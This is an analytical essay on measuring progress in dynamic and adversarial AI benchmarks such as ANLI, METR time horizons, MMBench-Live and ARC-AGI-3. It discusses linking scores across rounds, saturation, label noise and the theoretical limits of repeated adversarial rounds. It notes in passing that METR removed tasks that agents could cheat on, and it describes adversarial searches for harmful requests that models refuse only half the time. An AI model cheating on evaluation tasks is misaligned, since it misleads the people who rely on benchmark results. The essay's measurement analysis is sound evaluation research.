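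Results for models beyond the original range are less precise. On refusing harmful requests, the best reference model had an ability of 1.05. A short adaptive test put Falcon-H1R-7B at 4.91, and the full set of anchors put it at 3.60. Adding the new questions brought these estimates closer together, to 3.12 and 3.28. On a question whose difficulty equals the best reference model's ability, an ability of 4.91 implies a failure rate of 2%, and 3.28 implies nearly 10%. The new questions helped less with Phi-4-reasoning-plus on resisting pressure, where the two final estimates were still 0.6 apart, with stated errors of 0.02 and 0.04. Those errors understate the uncertainty because they treat the questions' difficulties as known.

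Both systems need answers to individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use overall scores instead. They give each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models that had run on at least four. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, but the method doesn't need any model to have run on every benchmark. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

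A dynamic benchmark could treat each round as a separate benchmark in such a fit. The difficulty estimate for the newest round would be the least certain, because Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models do well. Their method also reduces capability to one number, so it can mispredict scores on particular kinds of task. On a coding benchmark, it predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a test of geographic images tended to favour Google's models over Anthropic's. If ANLI's organisers had used this method, the change from questions about numbers to other kinds of reasoning would have caused similar errors.

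### METR's revised time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, it replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1 (METR, 2026). METR added tasks, changed or removed others that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and moved to the Inspect software. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models measured under version 1.0. These models serve as anchors between the two versions, and most of their new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

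*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 for seven systems, half the number METR re-estimated, and fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope would be 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so the revision seems to have stretched the scale as well as shifting it. A model with four times the horizon of another under version 1.0 would have about 5.3 times its horizon under version 1.1.

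The stretch affects estimates of the pace of progress. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, cites METR's earlier estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, and puts the pace after the update at about tenfold a year. Costa's slope would turn 3.3-fold growth into 4.2-fold growth with no change in the models. Most of the jump to tenfold must therefore have another cause, such as faster progress in recent years.

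Seven systems are too few to estimate the stretch precisely. The slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out each system in turn, so no single system explains the stretch, but the confidence interval almost reaches 1. Costa calculates that a link of this size can reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more. Detecting one of 10% would take about 31 shared systems if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Anchors chosen to cover the full score range could reduce that number. Costa also lists a panel of open-weight models, which anyone can keep running, as a helpful design.

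Whether a revision stretches the gaps between systems' scores can also depend on the scale used. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.976 in log-odds, 1.312 in percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the percentages. An organiser who chose the scale after seeing the results could report either a nearly uniform shift or a large stretch. Publishing the choice of scale beforehand prevents this.

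The scale can change even when the tasks and answers stay the same. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing an error in its statistical model had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the figures for 1.0 and 1.1 as separate, labelled series, which is the safest way to publish them while the link between them is so uncertain.

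### When rounds share no common difficulty

The Rasch link assumes that a new round is harder by the same amount for every model. That assumption fails in adversarial rounds because they are especially hard for the target model and its relatives.

ANLI's scores show how large the error can be. Suppose ALBERT's round 1 score of 73.6% were missing and an organiser estimated it from ALBERT's 58.6% on round 2, using one fully trained model from the original grid as the anchor. The estimate would be 67.1% with BERT, 74.2% with XLNet and 80.6% with RoBERTa. BERT's score is lowered on round 1, where it was the target, so round 2 looks only slightly harder. RoBERTa was the target on round 2, which makes that round look much harder. XLNet, which was never a target, gives an estimate within a point of the actual score. Sampling error is about two points, so XLNet's accuracy could be partly luck, but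 the errors of roughly seven points in opposite directions with BERT and RoBERTa probably aren't. Organisers should choose anchors that are unrelated to any round's target.

Training on a round's examples also breaks the link between rounds. The gap in difficulty between rounds 1 and 2, calculated from the RoBERTa target's scores, was 2.2 on the log-odds scale before the model trained on round 2's examples and 1.1 afterwards. An anchor model should therefore have the same training data when it is scored on both rounds. For each round, either all or none of the models it helps to compare should have trained on that round's examples.

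Wang and colleagues' results show that even a search for questions of medium difficulty can find weaknesses peculiar to one model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the search looked for harmful requests that the model would refuse about half the time. The difficulties fitted on all nine reference models predicted that it would refuse 83% of them. In most other cases the predicted rate was much closer to half, so the common scale was usable overall, but it would have been badly wrong for this model on questions found by attacking it.

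More elaborate statistics cannot easily solve this, because they need data from many language models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting item response models in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language model benchmarks. The classical methods could be too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few language models or when the language models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. A new adversarial round is likely to have both problems, because it will probably have only a handful of entries, including several variants of the same base model.

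A high rank correlation between two versions of a benchmark shows that they put models in a similar order. Some organisers also cite it as evidence that the versions are comparable, but the correlation would be 1 even if every score fell by 20 points. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an automatic system that writes new versions of MMBench, a test of models that interpret images. For six models, the rank correlation between the original and the update was 0.83. It was also 0.83 for another update, built with Qwen models in place of GPT models in part of the system.

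Five of the six models nevertheless scored between 2.2 and 3.1 points lower on the Qwen-built update than on the other. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 2.0 points higher and moved from third place to first. Models from the same family helped to build that update, which may have favoured it. If an organiser published the two updates as successive rounds, they could report the same rank correlation for both, but one model would appear to improve and the other five to get worse.

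## Deciding when a task is solved

A common scale can show that models have improved between rounds, but organisers also need to know when a task is solved. People who call a task solved may mean that the best models have saturated the current test set, that annotators can no longer fool the model, or that the model does the task as well as people do. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a high score on the latest round is mostly evidence of saturation.

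### Saturating the current test set

According to Meta AI, a new Dynabench round can start once new models "catch most or all of the examples that fooled previous models". This rule covers only examples already collected, so a model can meet it and still be easy to fool with new ones. The RoBERTa models that annotators faced in ANLI's round 2 got 68.7% of round 1's test right, yet they made verified errors on about 8% of the new examples.

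The rule also leaves "most" undefined. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter definition, calling a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models are tied but not near that level, at 45% for example, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant, since a better model may still pull ahead.

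Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), so a tie gives 1 and a wide gap gives nearly 0. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that huge test sets don't dominate. If the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth scores 92%, the index is 0.79, but with the full number of questions it would be below 0.001. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though their order changed little. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark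 whose top five models tied at 45% would get a 1. The 29 may therefore include benchmarks where scores have stalled well below 100%.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, though only four of the 60 were private. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that continually updated benchmarks such as Dynabench resist saturation, but they base this on qualitative observation and did not test it.

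Near the top of the scale, a round of ordinary size is too small to measure progress. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that going from 98% to 98.1%, a difference of one question on a 1,000-question test, removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%. They estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes two orders of magnitude more data. A simple binomial calculation gives a factor of about 12, but most rounds can't collect even that much more data.

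### Running out of errors to find

Each round's test set can saturate, and the process would end if annotators stopped finding errors, although Meta AI wrote in 2020 that dynamic benchmarking "cannot saturate".

Suppose annotators make 1,000 attempts and checkers confirm no model errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The organisers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. One confirmed error would raise that limit to about 0.47%.

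The limit applies only to those annotators, texts and rules, so organisers have to fix all three in advance. Kiela and colleagues expect expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers. The number of people also matters, because the calculation assumes independent attempts. If 20 people made 50 attempts each and mostly reused their own tricks, the evidence would be closer to 20 observations than to 1,000. Even if all 20 failed, as many as 14% of similar people might have a trick that works.

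A persistent attacker can also have a much higher chance of success than the rate per attempt. At 0.3% per attempt, someone with ten tries on a passage has a 3% chance of success, and someone with 100 tries has a 26% chance. These figures assume that annotators learn nothing from the model's replies, so the real chances are probably higher. The choice of texts also matters. In the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, models became harder to fool on ten passages but did not improve on NLI tests with other texts.

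The organisers also need to define an error. In question answering, Bartolo and colleagues gave the model the win if the word overlap between its answer and the annotator's exceeded an F1 of 40%. A higher threshold would have turned some of the model's wins into errors. They then checked whether other people could answer each question, which removed about 17% of the test questions written against RoBERTa. They acknowledge that this check can remove valid questions. A model could fail on many such questions and still have a verified error rate of zero, so organisers should also publish the unverified errors.

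Finally, the organiser has to fix the number of attempts beforehand. An organiser who collects 10,000 attempts and reports the best stretch of 1,000 cannot use the 0.3% limit.

### Comparing models with people

Each round needs its own human baseline because the human score that a model has to match changes from round to round. On Bartolo and colleagues' three question sets, people's F1 fell from 78.5 to 76.9 and then 73.7 as the target model got stronger. A model that scored 75 on all three would trail people on the first two and beat them on the last.

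Part of the fall comes from harder questions, but part may come from ambiguous ones, which make up more of the test when a strong model answers the clear questions. The share of questions that passed the answerability check fell from 87.95% for BiDAF to 82.63% for RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues note that a dataset's quality becomes harder to separate from its difficulty as the target model improves.

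The baseline also depends on how the organisers score people. Bartolo and colleagues used one randomly chosen person's answer to each question. Bowman and Dahl warn that a model can learn to predict the most common answer, while each person reports only their own judgement. Suppose 30% of people disagree with the majority on a fifth of the questions and everyone agrees on the rest. A typical person scores 94%, and a model that always gives the majority answer scores 100% without understanding the texts any better. A fairer comparison would be with the majority vote of a separate group of people.

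*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more demanding comparison. For NLI examples that 100 people had labelled, it compares the distribution of their labels with the probabilities that models gave each answer. Larger models came closer to the human distribution, but still differed from it substantially more than two groups of people differed from each other.

In rounds built like ANLI's, the test is made of the target model's verified errors, so selection also favours people, and they will beat the model on it. A test made of people's errors would favour the model in the same way. One remedy is to compare people and models on unfiltered questions. Another is to have the same annotators try to fool people under the same rules, then compare people's error rate with the target model's.

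### When label faults outnumber real errors

As models improve, label noise accounts for a growing share of their apparent errors. If 2% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that answers those examples correctly is still marked wrong on 2% of the test.

| Examples the model truly gets wrong | Examples marked wrong | Share of marked errors that are label faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 17% |
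| 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 1% | 3% | 67% |

A label error rate of 2% is realistic. The linguist who labelled ANLI's development sets for Williams and colleagues disagreed with the recorded answer on 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% of examples in the three rounds. About 3% more had several defensible answers. For example, one passage describes *Henry V* as a 2012 television film, and the right label for the statement "Henry V is 7 years old this year" depends on the date.

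On a test with 2% faulty labels, a model that scores 99% must have matched at least half of those labels. That would suggest it had memorised the test or learned the annotators' habits.

MultiNLI may already be close to its limit. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was marked wrong on, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people agreed with the model.

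Adversarial collection makes the problem worse, because a wrong label looks like a model error and so becomes a candidate for the test set. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of the examples they write and the target model truly errs on 1%. A thousand attempts then produce about 20 wrong labels and 10 real errors. If checkers remove nine-tenths of the wrong labels, two remain alongside the 10 real errors, so a sixth of the new test set is mislabelled and a perfect model would score only about 83%. If the target erred on 10%, the same checking would leave only about 2% of the test set mislabelled. ANLI's label noise did not rise over its rounds, but its targets still made verified errors on about 8% of examples. Organisers who face much stronger targets will need stricter checks to keep the highest achievable score from falling.

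### Whether more rounds keep helping

If the error rate stops falling, the task may be nearly solved, or the process may have stopped producing better models. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) shows mathematically how such a process can stall.

The analysis assumes that a perfect classifier exists, that each new model misclassifies at most a small fraction ε of its training mix, and that annotators can find all of the current model's errors. In each round, organisers train the next model on equal parts of the starting data, the current model's errors, and the errors from each earlier round. The final system is a majority vote of all the models.

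A majority vote of three models can greatly reduce error. If the starting data match the task, the first model errs on at most ε of it. Those errors make up half of the second model's training mix, so the second model gets at most a fraction 2ε of them wrong, and both models err on at most 2ε² of the task. Similar reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote fails only where at least two models err, which is at most 11ε² of the task. If ε is 5%, the error falls to 2.75% or less. If ε is above about 9%, this bound does not guarantee a gain.

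Further rounds may add nothing. For any weighting and any number of rounds, three or more, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote still errs on at least ε²/8 of the task. This happens because later models can forget what they learned from earlier errors. By the twentieth model, each earlier set of errors makes up only 5% of the mix, so a model with an overall error of 5% could fail one set completely.

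Label noise strengthens this result. Suppose a fraction δ of the task's examples have random labels, where δ is larger than ε. No model can learn random labels, so models keep getting these examples wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that the noisy examples make up at least a constant fraction of the mix for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Models trained on that mix may then do badly on ordinary, correctly labelled examples.

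Organisers can reduce the error further with a nested design, in which the majority vote of a full three-round benchmark replaces each of the three single models. The error falls to the order of ε³, but the design takes nine annotator rounds. The three benchmarks have to run one after another, because annotators working in parallel might find the same weaknesses. Shirali and colleagues also prove a lower bound of ε³/2, so the extra layer does not square the error again to ε⁴.

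These results are all bounds that assume idealised annotators, and they do not show that every benchmark stalls. The lower bound requires only that a bad sequence of models can occur, and good sequences may reach a much smaller error. To see how often stalling happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated 100 runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 50 on SNLI. Instead of human annotators, they used a program that gave more weight to misclassified examples. Average error levelled off above zero on both datasets, although a perfect score was possible.

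The simulations used small models of one type, so ε stayed roughly constant. In real benchmarks, organisers also switch to better models, as ANLI did when it replaced BERT with RoBERTa, and this lowers ε. Wallace and colleagues' updated models took the lead only after the first four of 20 rounds, so a real project can keep gaining well beyond the third round. When an error rate flattens, organisers can try a stronger type of model before concluding anything about the task.

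### Ordinary cases that drop out

Bowman and Dahl object that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. If that model already handles a skill well, the test will contain few examples of it, even if the task depends on it. A later model could lack that skill and still lose few points. It could even top the leaderboard by making different errors from the first model's, because the test has few examples that would expose them.

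*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a small model that illustrates the first risk. The model converts texts into graphs before comparing them. After training on SNLI, it scored 89.2% on SNLI and 28.5% on ANLI's round 1. Further training on ANLI raised the round 1 score to 57.6% but lowered the SNLI score to 78.2%, an 11-point loss that someone who looked only at ANLI would miss.

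Kiela and colleagues acknowledge the risk, so they recommend keeping old rounds and good static tests, and combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources. This approach would have revealed the loss on SNLI, but it works less well where the static tests are saturated or full of shortcuts. Organisers would do better to collect some new examples without a target model in every round and check them as carefully as the adversarial ones.

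Bowman and Dahl suggest regular testing on an ordinary benchmark, with occasional contests to see how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. This seems better because each model has its own attackers, so no model has an advantage or disadvantage from being tested on another model's failures.

### Where ANLI and ARC-AGI-3 stand

Recent ANLI scores come mostly from small models. The graph system scored 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9% on the three rounds. It was 16 points behind the 2020 RoBERTa on round 1 but close to it on rounds 2 and 3. The gap may be smaller on the later rounds because their examples were written to fool RoBERTa. On those two rounds, the graph system also scored only about two points higher than the RoBERTa that saw the statements without the passages.

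*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open-weight models on round 3 with solved examples in the prompt. The best F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, were 66.8 for Gemma 3 27B, 64.1 for Qwen 3 30B and 63.9 for Phi-4. These scores are probably slightly inflated, because each is the best of several prompt designs. On the "Beat the AI" questions, the top F1 was 68.5, below the human score on each of Bartolo and colleagues' three sets.

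These models still have room to improve on ANLI. If about a third of their answers are wrong, a 2.2% rate of faulty labels can explain at most 7% of the apparent errors. But we can infer little from their scores about the best models of 2026, whose developers do not seem to have published ANLI results by round. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B scored below 70% on round 3, but they tested it without the training that turns such a model into an assistant. So it is unclear whether current frontier models have saturated ANLI.

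Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but scores on its newest version, ARC-AGI-3, rose quickly in 2026. This version tests reasoning in interactive environments. When it launched in March, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

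The 100% shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these environments with suitable software around it, but not that it is better than Claude Fable 5.2, which leads by almost nine points when both use the standard setup. Changing the setup adds about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models. Calling ARC-AGI-3 saturated is therefore reasonable for the adapted setup but premature for the standard one. Neither score shows whether designers could still build new environments that people solve and GPT-6.2 Astra does not.
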